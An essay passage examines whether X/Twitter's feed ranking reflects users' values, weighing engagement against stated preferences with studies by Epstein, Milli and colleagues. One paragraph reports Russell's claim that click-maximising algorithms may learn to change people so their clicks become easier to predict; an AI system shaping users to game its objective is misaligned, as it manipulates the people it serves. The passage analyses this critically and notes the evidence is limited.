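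Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the most recent tweets, so the algorithm predicted behaviour well enough to keep them reading. It also did slightly better than the chronological list at showing people tweets they said they wanted, although it did worse for political tweets. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want.

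In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. The posts people liked and reposted also tended to match their values. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

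Following, liking and replying are all behaviour, so the problem may be that X misreads some behaviour, more than that it learns from behaviour at all. Suppose Ines replies angrily to a politician she despises. Once his post was on her screen, she chose to reply rather than ignore it, but she may have wished she had never seen it. An algorithm that treats her reply as a request for more such posts is wrong about which options she was choosing between. Russell's broad view of the evidence could allow for this, because a machine could learn that a reply and a follow mean different things.

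Epstein and colleagues have not shown that replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. A mismatch between a user's values and the values in a post is not always a failure, since someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it.

Russell makes the more serious accusation that click-maximising algorithms learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Such a feed would satisfy preferences it had produced. Milli and colleagues could not test this, because they compared feeds at only one point in time. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party. These results are evidence against a large, quick effect on one attitude, but they do not show whether people's clicks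 became more predictable.

Since clicks can mislead, a company might instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and choosing the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had chosen. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The small pool may have contributed to this result, since about half the tweets came from Twitter's ranking and few may have been civil tweets from opponents.

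Stated judgements are therefore not automatically a truer measure of what people value. Ines may believe that a good citizen listens to the other side, yet say no to each tweet from that side when a survey asks her about it. Her answers would then reflect her reactions to single tweets, but not a value she holds about her feed as a whole. The pattern also depends on which groups are studied. Milli and colleagues report that a study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where engagement increased exposure to people's own group and stated preferences reduced it.

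They also tried a ranking that used the same stated preferences but broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Here the researchers added a standard of their own, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for an AI system's role. To find out whether users share that standard, the researchers would have to ask users what kind of feed they want, then check whether users still endorse it after using it for a while.
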